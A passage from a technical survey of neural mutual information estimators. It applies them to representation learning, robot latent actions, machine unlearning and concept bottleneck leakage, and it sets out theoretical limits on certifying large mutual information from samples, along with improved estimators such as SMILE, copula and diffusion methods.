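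The MINE estimates are not believable as values in nats. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so information about which one an encoder received cannot exceed ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, and six of the seven estimates are above that. For continuous images, the true value is often infinite. The ranking of the encoders is better supported, because it largely agrees with the ranking by how closely the rebuilt images match the originals (the rank correlation is 0.86). Hjelm and colleagues relied only on this agreement and on the order of the encoders. They reported a single figure for each MINE score, with no spread over repeated runs.

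They were also cautious about using the Donsker-Varadhan bound as a training objective, because it became highly unstable when they reduced the number of shuffled pairs. They preferred objectives that do not try to estimate the exact mutual information, since they needed to maximise it but did not need its value.

In *Explaining Representation by Mutual Information*, Gu (2021) examined which parts of an image are represented in a frozen network that classifies bird photographs from one example per species. Gu trained an InfoNCE critic to estimate the mutual information between local features from an early block and the vector from the final pooling layer, then drew the estimates as a heat map over each photograph. The vector appeared to hold information about almost the whole bird, though less about the breast, and about some irrelevant details such as branches.

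This conclusion needs a ranking of locations within one photograph. An InfoNCE critic can add any function of z to its scores, but this doesn't change that ranking because every location in a photograph shares the same z. However, Gu's evidence is visual, with no numerical check of the maps.

### Robot actions and sensor readings

The concept in MVP-LAM is a robot's action, given as seven numbers for the movement of the arm and the state of the gripper. Videos of people handling objects don't include these numbers, so some robotics researchers train a model to compress the change between two frames into a code, called a latent action, and use the codes as substitute labels. The codes are useful only if they hold information about the real action, but they can easily encode camera movement instead. Lee and colleagues trained their model on videos filmed from several viewpoints at once. The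 code from one camera had to help predict the next frame from another, which makes the code less likely to store anything specific to one viewpoint.

Lee and colleagues then estimated I(Z;A), the mutual information between the code Z and the true action A, on a robot dataset that records both. They used Kraskov's nearest-neighbour estimator, the Barber-Agakov estimator and MINE, and their model scored highest with all three. Because the estimators have different biases, they compared models only within each estimator and checked whether the ranking was consistent. However, they also report 62% more mutual information than an earlier model, and that figure depends on the estimated values, not just the ranking.

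This is the most thoroughly checked of the robotics results. The neural estimates come from held-out data, the error bars cover four seeds, and shuffling the test pairs greatly reduced the estimates. On the same dataset, a linear regression also predicted actions better from the new model's codes. On simulated robot tasks, a controller pretrained with the new codes succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 39.6% for one pretrained with the earlier model's codes.

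Lee and colleagues also measured the entropy of the codes, to rule out that some models scored higher simply because their codes were more varied. They found between 13.9 and 14.3 bits for all four models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measured entropy of N samples cannot exceed log₂ N, and 20,000 samples that were all different would give 14.29 bits. The figures may be similar just because nearly every code in the sample was unique. Lee and colleagues also point out that a high I(Z;A) does not show that a code leaves out the viewpoint, since a code can contain information about both A and the viewpoint.

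*HiMaCon* (2025) uses MINE for a more complicated quantity. The method learns a vector z for each moment of a robot demonstration, from two cameras and the arm's own position sensors. To test whether z captures the links between the sensors, the study estimates the mutual information between two sensors X and Y given z. MINE does not estimate this directly, so the study combines four separate estimates:

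I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(XY;Z) − I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z),

where XY is the two readings joined into one vector. For the two cameras, the result was 3.80, compared with 2.01 for a simpler variant of the method. For each camera paired with the position sensors, it was 4.83 compared with 3.13.

The conclusion depends only on the ranking, but the evidence for that ranking is weaker than the evidence in MVP-LAM. Two of the four terms are added and two are subtracted, so their combination would not be a bound even if each term were a true lower bound. The published comparison also has no error bars, although the success rates in the same study do.

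A higher I(X;Y|Z) doesn't by itself show that z has captured more of what the two sensors share. It equals I(X;Y) if z is constant and is zero if z holds everything they share. If both sensors read the same fair bit, for example, a constant z gives 0.693 nats and a z that copies the bit gives zero. The better evidence for the method is that robot policies trained with its vectors succeeded more often. With one type of policy, they succeeded on 89.6% of attempts, compared with 81.5% for the simpler variant.

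### Whether information survives unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain training examples from a trained model, usually for privacy. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had been retrained from scratch without those examples. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, showed that tests of a model's outputs can miss a failure to unlearn. They built a deliberately superficial method that retrains only the last layer of an image classifier so that it no longer predicts the forgotten class, and leaves every earlier layer unchanged. With 6.2 seconds of training, this method beat five published ones on a membership inference attack, a standard test of whether a model's outputs reveal that an example was in its training data.

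Their alternative looks inside the network. The label Y records whether an image belongs to the set to be forgotten, and an InfoNCE critic estimates I(Z;Y) at each of several late layers. The critic for a layer has the same architecture as the rest of the network above that layer, with fresh weights, so early layers get a deeper critic. The information difference index, or IDI, then compares three models:

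IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained),

where the sums run over the layers. An index of 0 matches the retrained model, and 1 matches the original. A negative index means that the unlearned model holds less information than the retrained one.

This design needs the retrained model because finding information about ships in a network does not show that the network was trained on them. Pictures of ships differ from other pictures, so a network that never saw a ship in training can still hold information about which images are ships.

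On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, several published methods were close to the original model. SALUN, which adjusts the weights most relevant to the forgotten data, had an index of 0.936, and fine-tuning with random labels had an index of 0.830. COLA, which Jeon and colleagues propose, had an index of 0.010. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, CF-5 nearly matched the retrained model on the membership attack (10.2 versus 9.4), but its index was 0.701.

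A separate experiment supports the ranking. Jeon and colleagues froze each CIFAR-10 encoder and trained a new last layer on 2% of the data. Accuracy on the forgotten class rose above 82% for SALUN, random labelling and a third method with a high index, but reached no more than 41% for the retrained model. The new layer was a linear classifier, so a simple probe also detected the leftover information in this case.

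The other checks vary in strength. The index differed little between five repetitions of each method. The estimates stayed between zero and H(Y), as true mutual information must, but a wrong estimate can also fall in that range. Replacing the retrained model with another reference left the order of the methods unchanged, but this follows from the formula whenever the original model holds more information than the reference. The critics were also trained on the same sets of images used to compute the estimates, so memorisation could have raised the scores.

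A network with random weights scored −1.281 on CIFAR-10. Jeon and colleagues take this as confirmation, because such a network has learned nothing about the forgotten class. But random layers can preserve information about the input, and the score may partly reflect how hard it is for the critic to use their features.

A ranking is enough to show that some methods leave more information than retraining does. Reading an index of 0.5 as half of the excess information also requires the differences between estimates to be accurate, which none of these checks test. Jeon and colleagues also warn against using the index alone, because a damaged model can score well. On ImageNet, the EU-10 method had an index of −0.051, but its test accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 75.9% for the retrained model.

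*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) sets a stricter standard for removing an attribute, such as a protected characteristic. The mutual information between the model's output and the attribute must be zero, or below a small tolerance. A lower bound cannot establish this, because the true mutual information could be higher than the bound.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

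A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of human concepts from the input, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. This should make the model's reasoning easy to inspect, but the predicted concepts are usually scores between 0 and 1, and the model can learn to encode extra information in their exact values. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), where Ĉ is the model's score for a concept, C the true label and Y the final answer.

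Researchers have mostly measured leakage without a statistics network. Each concept score is a single number, and older estimators work well in one dimension. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, estimates the density of each score by placing a small Gaussian around every sample, and uses the resulting leakage estimate as a training penalty. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also trains with a mutual information estimate, in this case between the concepts and the input. It reports more accurate predictions of both concepts and classes than with a simpler penalty, although this improvement does not show that the estimate was accurate.

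*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses leakage scores to rank four types of bottleneck model. The average excess information about the answer was 0.108 for the worst and 0.002 for the best, with one training run each. The best model's low score doesn't show that its bottleneck is sound, because the model predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

Subtracting I(C;Y) from I(Ĉ;Y) can also hide leakage. If a score loses 0.1 nats of the true concept's information about the answer and gains 0.1 nats from elsewhere, the difference is zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* by measuring I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information about the answer that the scores add beyond the true concepts. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores.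 The estimate is the difference between the two log losses.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data, setting leakage at 30 levels with five runs each. The estimates fell as leakage fell in nearly all settings, most steadily when the classifiers were boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and less steadily with a small neural network. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The researchers attribute these to noise and rely on the trend, so their conclusion requires the estimates to rank leakage levels correctly, but not to give accurate values in nats.

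## Why large mutual information cannot be certified from samples

A variational bound is certain to stay below the true mutual information only when its averages are exact. A finite sample can at best support a lower bound that holds with high probability. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that such a bound cannot be large without assumptions about the data. This limit comes from the amount of data, so a better critic or longer training does not remove it.

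### The limit of 2 ln N + 5

Take any rule that turns N pairs of observations into a number B. The rule may train a critic, count neighbours or do something nobody has thought of yet. Suppose that B is a valid lower bound at 99% confidence for every distribution: wherever the pairs come from, B is no higher than the true mutual information in at least 99% of samples. Statisticians call such a bound distribution-free. McAllester and Stratos proved that, for any distribution and any N of at least 50, at least 96% of samples then give

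B ≤ 2 ln N + 5.

For a million pairs the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits, even if the true mutual information is in the thousands. More data raises the limit very slowly. Certifying 100 nats would take at least 4 × 10²⁰ pairs.

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the limit is 26.6 nats. Six of the seven MINE scores that Hjelm and colleagues reported exceed it, so no distribution-free guarantee could support them.

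### Proof by a hidden share

A simpler version of the theorem concerns the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the joint distribution P from the shuffled distribution Q, which equals the mutual information. It gives the estimator an advantage that no real one has: complete knowledge of P. Only Q is unknown, and the estimator has N samples from it. Even so, a distribution-free lower bound at 99% confidence exceeds ln N in at most 4% of samples. The proof goes as follows:

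1. Build a decoy by mixing a 1/N share of P into Q: Q′ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P.
2. Every pair is at least 1/N times as probable under Q′ as under P. The ratio P/Q′ therefore never exceeds N, and the divergence of P from Q′ is at most ln N.
3. To sample from Q′, draw each pair from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The chance that all N pairs come from Q is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 for N ≥ 2 and approaches 1/e, or 37%. Such a sample contains no trace of the mixing.
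4. A valid bound can exceed ln N in at most 1% of samples from Q′, because it would be wrong there. Samples drawn entirely from Q make up at least a quarter of the total, so at most 4% of them can give a bound above ln N.
5. Those samples follow the same distribution as ordinary samples from Q, so the 4% limit applies to Q as well.

With 1,000 shuffled pairs, for example, the bound cannot reliably exceed 6.9 nats. Even if the true divergence is 50 nats, a sample of 1,000 pairs from a decoy distribution with a divergence of at most 6.9 nats would look exactly the same more than a third of the time.

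This problem arises in the partition term. Suppose a critic's scores run from 0 to F. The highest possible Donsker-Varadhan estimate is F, reached when every sampled joint pair scores F and every sampled shuffled pair scores 0. But a type of shuffled pair with probability 1/N is absent from at least a quarter of samples of N shuffled pairs. If pairs of that type also score F, the true partition term is at least exp(F)/N, and the true value of the bound is at most F − ln(exp(F)/N) = ln N. Training could raise F to 20 or 200 without any sign of the error in the sample.

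In practice nobody knows P, and the estimator has only N joint pairs, which it can shuffle. For this case, a different decoy draws at random, with replacement, from a fixed list of 148N² pairs sampled from the true distribution. A variable with M possible values has an entropy of at most ln M, so the decoy's mutual information is at most ln(148N²), or about 2 ln N + 5. But N draws from the list include a repeated entry only about 0.3% of the time, and without a repeat they have the same distribution as N draws from the true distribution. A rule that often gave more than 2 ln N + 5 on the real data would therefore also do so on draws from such lists, where the answer would be wrong.

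McAllester and Stratos use a related decoy that keeps the most probable outcomes and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of others. The sample would therefore reveal the change only if one of the rare outcomes occurred twice. Unlike the list argument, their proof is restricted to bounds that depend only on how many outcomes appeared once, twice and so on.

### The error in MINE's sample-size theorem

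This result contradicts a theorem in the original MINE paper. Belghazi and colleagues claimed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the best value the network can reach, given exact averages, if the number of samples n satisfies

n ≥ 2M² (d log(16KL√d/ε) + 2dM + log(2/δ)) / ε².

Here d is the number of weights in the critic, K bounds their size, L bounds how quickly the scores change with the weights, and M is the largest absolute score. The required number of samples grows only as a power of M, which would make large mutual information practical to measure.

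McAllester and Stratos traced the mistake to the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. For values in an interval of width R, the inequality requires a number of samples proportional to R². The scores T lie between −M and M, an interval of width 2M, but the partition term averages exp(T), which can be as large as exp(M). The proof uses the same M-based bound for both. Correcting the range replaces the factor M² with roughly exp(2M), which for M = 10 is 485 million instead of 100.

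Restricting the critic to small scores doesn't help, because scores between −M and M cannot produce a Donsker-Varadhan value above 2M. Representing I nats therefore requires M to be at least I/2, so exp(2M) is at least exp(I). The proof's second mistake is in its final step, which leaves out a factor of exp(M). An earlier step shows that taking the logarithm can magnify an error in the partition term by this factor.

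The separate theorem that MINE is consistent still holds, because its proof does not use the faulty step. But there is no longer any assurance that a realistic amount of data is enough.

### Variance grows exponentially even with the ideal critic

Song and Ermon reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They assumed that training had produced an ideal T and asked how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another.

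Let r be the density ratio. Its average over shuffled pairs is exactly 1, so its variance over shuffled pairs is

Var_shuffled[r] = E_shuffled[r²] − 1.

Weighting shuffled pairs by r turns them into joint pairs, which means that E_shuffled[r²] equals E_joint[r]. The exponential function is convex, so the average of r = exp(log r) is at least the exponential of the average of log r. That average, over joint pairs, is the mutual information. Hence

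Var_shuffled[r] = E_joint[r] − 1 ≥ exp(I) − 1.

The ideal T for the NWJ bound is log r + 1, which makes the second term of the estimate the mean of r over n independent shuffled pairs. The variance of r over such pairs is at least exp(I) − 1, so the variance of the mean is at least (exp(I) − 1)/n. The first term uses a separate sample of joint pairs and can only add variance, so the NWJ estimate has the same lower bound.

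| True mutual information (nats) | exp(I) − 1 | Shuffled pairs needed for a variance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 172 |
| 2.30 (ten classes, perfectly encoded) | 9 | 900 |
| 5 | 147 | 14,700 |
| 10 | 22,025 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 485 million | 48.5 billion |

A variance of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1 nats. The sample sizes in the table are minimums, and some distributions require many more pairs. For the correlated Gaussian variables in most benchmarks, the variance of r is exp(2I) − 1, so 10 nats requires 48.5 billion pairs, the number the table gives for 20 nats.

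For MINE, the theorem covers only the limit of large n, where n times the variance of the estimate approaches a value of at least exp(I) − 1. With many shuffled pairs, the sampled partition term is close to its true value of 1. The slope of the logarithm is 1 at that point, so taking the logarithm leaves the fluctuations nearly unchanged.

An imperfect critic can have lower variance, but Song and Ermon point out that its bound is looser. Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021), in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation*, restate the variance result for any critic T, with the exponent now the divergence between the distribution that T implies and the shuffled distribution. A critic that implies strong dependence therefore has a noisy partition term, whether or not the critic is correct.

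Song and Ermon measured the effect on 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, with a joint critic and batches of 64:

| True value (nats) | NWJ bias | NWJ variance | InfoNCE bias | InfoNCE variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.36 | 2.31 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 99.0 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

The variance figure of 99 is rough, because the mean squared error listed for the same setting is 28.43, and a mean squared error cannot be smaller than the variance of the same estimates. The steep rise in variance is still clear. Cubing one of the variables, which makes the ratio harder to learn, reduced the NWJ variance at 10 nats to 3.23 but increased the bias to 4.70.

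### How a sampled lower bound can exceed the truth

Poole and colleagues pointed out that a sampled MINE value is not a true lower bound on mutual information, because it is biased upward. MINE subtracts the logarithm of a noisy partition term, and by Jensen's inequality that logarithm is too low on average. The bias also grows exponentially with the mutual information.

With the ideal T and a large number n of shuffled pairs, the excess is about Var_shuffled[r]/(2n), which is at least (exp(I) − 1)/(2n). For the noisy bit, the excess was only 0.003 nats with 100 shuffled pairs, but when the mutual information is 10 nats, reducing the excess to 0.01 nats takes more than a million pairs.

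With far fewer pairs, the estimate can look stable and still be badly wrong. Suppose X takes 22,026 equally likely values and Y is a copy of it, so the true mutual information is 10 nats. Let T score matching pairs 15 and all others 0. With exact averages, the bound is 9.99 nats. But only one shuffled pair in 22,026 matches on average, so 96% of samples of 1,000 shuffled pairs contain no match at all. In those samples every exp(T) is 1, the logarithm of their average is zero, and the estimate is 15 nats. Raising the score of matching pairs to 30 would raise the estimate to 30. Repeating the measurement with new samples would usually give the same wrong number, so small error bars don't show that the estimate is accurate.

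McAllester and Stratos compared the estimators on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, training each for 3,000 steps on fresh batches of 128 pairs. They tuned each estimator's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the known mutual information, which is impossible on real data because the true value is unknown.

| True value (nats) | Donsker-Varadhan | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
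| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 |

The first three estimates in the last row exceed 30.7 nats, the theorem's limit even when all 384,000 training pairs are counted. They are below the true value, but the samples did not guarantee that. McAllester and Stratos also warn that these runs are unusually good, because numerical overflow often made the estimates completely wrong.

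### The InfoNCE cap

InfoNCE avoids unstable estimates because its value cannot exceed ln K for a batch of K examples, whatever critic is used. In McAllester and Stratos's experiment, K was 128 and the true mutual information was 106.29 nats, but InfoNCE estimated 4.85, which is ln 128. In Song and Ermon's test, K was 64 and the estimate was 4.11 when the true value was 10 nats, just below the limit of ln 64 = 4.16.

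InfoNCE needs at least exp(I) candidates to raise its cap to the true mutual information I. For 10 nats, that means a batch of 22,027, with 485 million pairs to score if the batch supplies all the candidates. Like NWJ, InfoNCE therefore needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with I, but having too few makes its estimate low rather than noisy.

A batch with log K equal to the true mutual information is still too small. Ryu and colleagues show that InfoNCE falls short of the mutual information for any finite K, even with the best critic, because it is a tight bound on a different divergence. For example, if a layer perfectly encodes a concept with four equally common values, the mutual information is 2 bits, but InfoNCE reaches 1.32 bits with K = 4 and 1.97 with K = 64. Ryu and colleagues overstate the shortfall by calculating a maximum of 1.19 bits for K = 4 when the true value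 is 2 bits, but their qualitative conclusion holds.

### Consistency tests on images

A ranking can be right even when the values are wrong, so Song and Ermon also tested whether estimates obey basic properties of mutual information. These tests don't require knowing the true value.

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. X was an image, and Y was the same image with everything below the top t rows blacked out. Three of the four estimators compared, InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE, used the same convolutional critic. SMILE is a variant of MINE that clips extreme scores in the partition term. The fourth, a generative estimator, fitted separate models to the joint distribution and to each variable and compared their probabilities.

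The independence test checked that the estimate was zero when Y showed none of the image. In the data-processing test, X was two copies of an image, and Y was the top t rows of one and the top t − 3 rows of the other. The second set of rows repeats part of the first, so the estimate should be the same as for one image and its top t rows. In the additivity test, X was two unrelated images and Y was the top t rows of each, so the estimate should be twice that for one image.

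| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed |
| MINE | passed | failed on MNIST | failed |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed |
| Generative | failed | failed on CIFAR-10 | passed |

Song and Ermon suggest that MINE failed on MNIST because of numerical instability, and that the generative model was too limited for CIFAR-10. In the additivity test, the ratio came close to 2 for the three critic-based estimators only when Y showed very few rows. As Y showed more rows, the ratio fell towards 1, so two images appeared to share no more information with their visible parts than one image did.

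This failure undermines rankings as well as values. If one layer kept the details of two objects and another of only one, a saturated estimator could score them equally. It could also pass the data-processing test for the wrong reason. When Song and Ermon repeated the tests on MNIST with randomly scaled, rotated or shifted copies instead of cropped ones, InfoNCE scored 1.00 on both data processing and additivity in all three cases, although the correct additivity score was 2. An estimate stuck at log K would produce this pattern.

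MINE's results in the repeat were erratic. Its data-processing ratio was 1.30 for rotation, although the true ratio cannot exceed 1. Its additivity ratio was 2.09 for rotation but only 1.41 for shifts. None of the estimators did well on every test.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed, but an estimate can be accurate without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos themselves recommend a difference-of-entropies estimator, which guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. Ryu and colleagues make a similar point about methods that average a learned log density ratio directly instead of using it in a variational bound. The theorem does not apply to these methods because their estimates are not guaranteed to stay below the true mutual information.

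Foresti and colleagues argue that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information for every estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution. They illustrate this with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a label recording which of k equal intervals it falls in. The mutual information I is ln k. N samples can fall in at most N intervals, so seeing all k intervals takes at least k = exp(I) samples. This example does not prove the claim for every estimator, but in their experiments the estimates levelled off at high mutual information for every estimator and distribution they tested.

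Assumptions about the distribution can remove this limit. Suppose a researcher knows that two vectors are Gaussian, each with 100 independent coordinates, and that only matching coordinates are correlated. If every correlation is 0.8, the mutual information is 51 nats. With 10,000 samples, the researcher can estimate the correlations and calculate the mutual information with a standard error of about 0.08 nats. The distribution-free limit for the same sample is 23.4 nats. This result depends entirely on the Gaussian assumption, which is hard to justify for the activations of a trained network.

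Weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) obtains finite-sample error bounds for smooth densities that stay between two positive constants. In those bounds, the part of the mean squared error due to learning the densities shrinks as N^(−2a), where N is the sample size, a = 2α/(2α + d), α measures smoothness and d is the total number of coordinates. If α is 2, halving this part takes twice as much data when d is 4 and more than 10¹⁹ times as much when d is 512. Keeping the densities between fixed constants also limits how large the mutual information can be.

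An exponential dependence on mutual information can also be hidden in an assumption. Foresti and colleagues derive a sample requirement for MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models, that grows more slowly than the mutual information I. Their result assumes a limit on how fast the gradient of the log density changes. For a single pair of correlated Gaussian variables, they show that this rate grows roughly as exp(2I), so the assumption is mild only when the information is spread over many coordinates.

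The limit also depends on the measure. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the theorem to f-mutual information, a family of measures that replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with other ways of comparing the joint and shuffled distributions. The limit becomes the largest value the measure can take on a set of outcomes whose size grows as N². For ordinary mutual information, this is again about 2 ln N. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, and its limit is so close to 1 that the theorem hardly restricts it.

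Finally, the limit matters only when the mutual information is large. Even at N = 50, the limit is 12.8 nats, and a label would need about 371,000 equally common values to have that much entropy. A ten-class concept has at most 2.30 nats, which is far below the limit.

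## Improved estimators and how far they go

The limit that McAllester and Stratos proved applies only to lower bounds guaranteed to hold for every distribution, so an estimator can avoid it by giving up the guarantee, by assuming something about the data, or both. Many researchers therefore see the failures of MINE and InfoNCE as faults of those methods, and have proposed replacements. Foresti and colleagues found that none of the families they compared was best in every case, so the choice of estimator depends on what each method assumes and whether a layer's activations satisfy those assumptions.

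### Clipping the partition term

Most of MINE's variance comes from rare shuffled pairs with very high scores. SMILE, which Song and Ermon introduced, limits how much any one of them can contribute:

I_SMILE = E_joint[T] − log E_shuffled[clip(exp(T), e^−τ, e^τ)].

The clip function replaces values above e^τ with e^τ and values below e^−τ with e^−τ. It does not change the scores of joint pairs. As τ grows, the formula approaches MINE's.

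Clipping T's scores at fixed limits makes sense only if the scores have a fixed zero point. MINE's objective is unchanged when a constant is added to T, so the limits would fall in arbitrary places. Song and Ermon fix the constant by training T as a classifier, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, and use the clipped formula only to compute the estimate afterwards.

Clipping keeps each value between e^−τ and e^τ, so the variance of the average over n shuffled pairs is at most (e^τ − e^−τ)²/(4n), whatever the true mutual information. Song and Ermon leave out the square, and the variance can exceed their stated bound when the values are split evenly between the two limits. For τ = 5, the correct bound is about 5,500/n, compared with a minimum variance of 22,025/n for the ideal T at 10 nats without clipping.

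Clipping introduces a bias that remains even with exact averages and the best T. In the earlier example, a variable with 22,026 equally likely values shares 10 nats with its copy. Clipping with τ = 5 shrinks the partition term from 1 to 0.0135 and raises the estimate to 14.3 nats. For the noisy bit, clipping with τ = 1 raises the lower score from −1.609 to −1, which reduces the estimate from 0.368 to 0.287 nats. Because the estimate can exceed the true value, SMILE is not a lower bound, and Song and Ermon put "lower bound" in quotation marks when they spell out its name.

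They measured the effect on 20-dimensional Gaussian variables with 10 nats of mutual information, with and without cubing one variable:

| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Bias, cubed | Variance, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NWJ | 2.97 | 99.0 | 4.70 | 3.23 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 2.16 | 0.30 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 2.16 | 0.26 |
| SMILE, no clipping | 0.22 | 1.54 | 2.81 | 0.94 |

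The variance is far lower than NWJ's, but clipping explains only part of the difference. The last row has no clipping and a variance of 1.54, so most of the gain on the Gaussian task must come from the other differences from NWJ, which are the classifier training and the logarithm around the partition term. Clipping then cuts the remaining variance by a factor of three to five.

SMILE works well if density ratios beyond the clipping limits contribute little to the partition term. A ten-class label easily meets this condition. Even if a layer encodes the label perfectly, the largest log density ratio is 2.3, and clipping at τ = 5 changes the estimate by less than 0.01 nats. But the variance that SMILE was designed to reduce is also small in this case.

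### The difference of two cross-entropies

McAllester and Stratos do without a critic. Mutual information is H(X) − H(X|Y), so they fit one probability model q(x) to X alone and another, q(x|y), to X given Y. Their estimate is the difference between the two average losses:

Î = E[−log q(x)] − E[−log q(x|y)].

Each average is a cross-entropy, which exceeds the true entropy by the divergence of the model from the truth. The error of the estimate is therefore

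Î − I = D(p(x) ‖ q(x)) − E_y[D(p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y))].

The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because a poor model of X alone raises it and a poor model of X given Y lowers it.

In return, the method has manageable sampling error because it never averages an exponential. If the loss on a single example lies between 0 and F, the average loss of a fixed model on N fresh examples is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For a maximum loss of 100 nats and 10,000 examples, that is 1.6 nats at 99% confidence. We can't tell from any sample how far the cross-entropy is above the entropy, since a better model might exist. McAllester and Stratos compare proving a lower bound on entropy to proving that superintelligence doesn't exist. Their method assumes that the two models are either both nearly right or wrong by similar amounts.

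The difference of entropies, using a model with the correct Gaussian form, gave 104.18 nats on the 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, where the true mutual information was 106.29 and MINE gave 34.56. A logistic model, which has the wrong form, gave 104.16, but this is a mild test because a logistic curve looks much like a Gaussian one. Cubing the data is a harder test. Song and Ermon's generative estimator, which also relies on separately fitted models, had a bias of only 0.17 on Gaussian data at 10 nats, but 3.55 after cubing, worse than any version of SMILE. Foresti and colleagues attribute the bias of such methods to the joint model implying a distribution for X that differs from the separately fitted one, so the errors don't cancel.

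McAllester and Stratos also applied their estimator to text. It gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. When they shuffled the pairs, which should bring the mutual information to zero, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. These errors are small compared with 120 bits, but the true values for the real pairs are unknown. With the 68,348 article pairs in the training set, a distribution-free method can guarantee at most about 39 bits, so accepting the estimate of 120 requires trusting the language models.

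For a layer and a label, the method is much safer if the label takes the place of X. Counting labels gives H(C) almost exactly, so the only cross-entropy left to estimate is the loss of a classifier that predicts the label from the layer. On held-out data, an imperfect classifier can only lower the estimate on average, so the estimate is again a lower bound on average.

### Normalizing flows and vector copulas

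A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns data into a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Invertible changes preserve mutual information, so a researcher can apply one flow to X and another to Y and measure the dependence between the outputs. If the two outputs are jointly Gaussian, the answer has a formula:

I = ½ log( det Σ₁ · det Σ₂ / det Σ₁₂ ),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two outputs and Σ₁₂ is the covariance matrix of both together. For two single numbers with correlation ρ, this is the familiar −½ log(1 − ρ²).

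The condition can fail even when each variable is Gaussian, because the two may not be jointly Gaussian. Suppose U and V are standard Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 on half of the inputs and −0.9 on the other half. Their overall correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero, but their mutual information is at least 0.14 nats. Foresti and colleagues cite a result that this kind of error is at most the divergence of the true joint distribution from the fitted one, provided that the fitted distributions of the individual variables are the marginals of the fitted joint distribution. They consider choosing a simple family of distributions a strong assumption that limits such methods on real data.

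Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, relax it. A copula describes how variables depend on each other once their individual distributions have been factored out. For a single number, replacing each value with its percentile makes the distribution uniform. The vector rank does the same for a whole vector and spreads the data evenly over a unit cube. If u and v are the vector ranks of x and y, then

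p(x,y) = p(x) p(y) c(u,v),

where c is the density of the copula. So c is the density ratio, and it is also a probability density in its own right. That means a researcher can fit it by maximum likelihood, with no shuffled pairs and no partition term. The procedure is:

1. Train one flow on X and one on Y, and convert their outputs to ranks.
2. Fit c as a mixture of K Gaussian copulas.
3. Double K until the likelihood on held-out pairs stops improving.
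4. Average log c over the joint pairs.

The flows can be large, because learning one variable at a time is easier than learning the joint distribution. Only the dependence gets a simple model, and K can be changed without retraining the flows. In the example above, a mixture of two components with correlations 0.9 and −0.9 fits exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the flows are flexible enough and K is large enough.

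With limited data, the method relies on a modest number of Gaussian components to describe the dependence. The theory also requires the two variables to have a joint density. Two activation vectors can have one, but an activation vector and a digit label cannot, so the method does not directly apply to measuring the information between a layer and a discrete concept.

### Diffusion and bridge estimators

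A diffusion model adds noise to data in small steps and trains a network to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. MINDE uses two such processes. Process A starts from joint pairs and process B from shuffled pairs, and both add the same noise. The mutual information is then a running total of how much their scores differ:

I(X;Y) ≈ ∫ E_A[ (g(t)²/2) ‖s_A(x_t, t) − s_B(x_t, t)‖² ] dt.

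Here s_A and s_B are the two scores, x_t is a noisy pair from process A at time t, and g(t) sets how fast noise enters. If X and Y are independent, the two processes are identical and the integral is zero.

For two Gaussian variables with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, the integral can be worked out by hand. It equals the exact mutual information, 0.511 nats, of which 0.424 comes from noise variances below 1. Accuracy therefore matters most at low noise, which is also where the density has its finest detail.

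InfoBridge, which Foresti and colleagues describe alongside MINDE, compares drifts instead of scores. A drift is the average direction in which a random process moves from a given point at a given time. The formula has the same shape,

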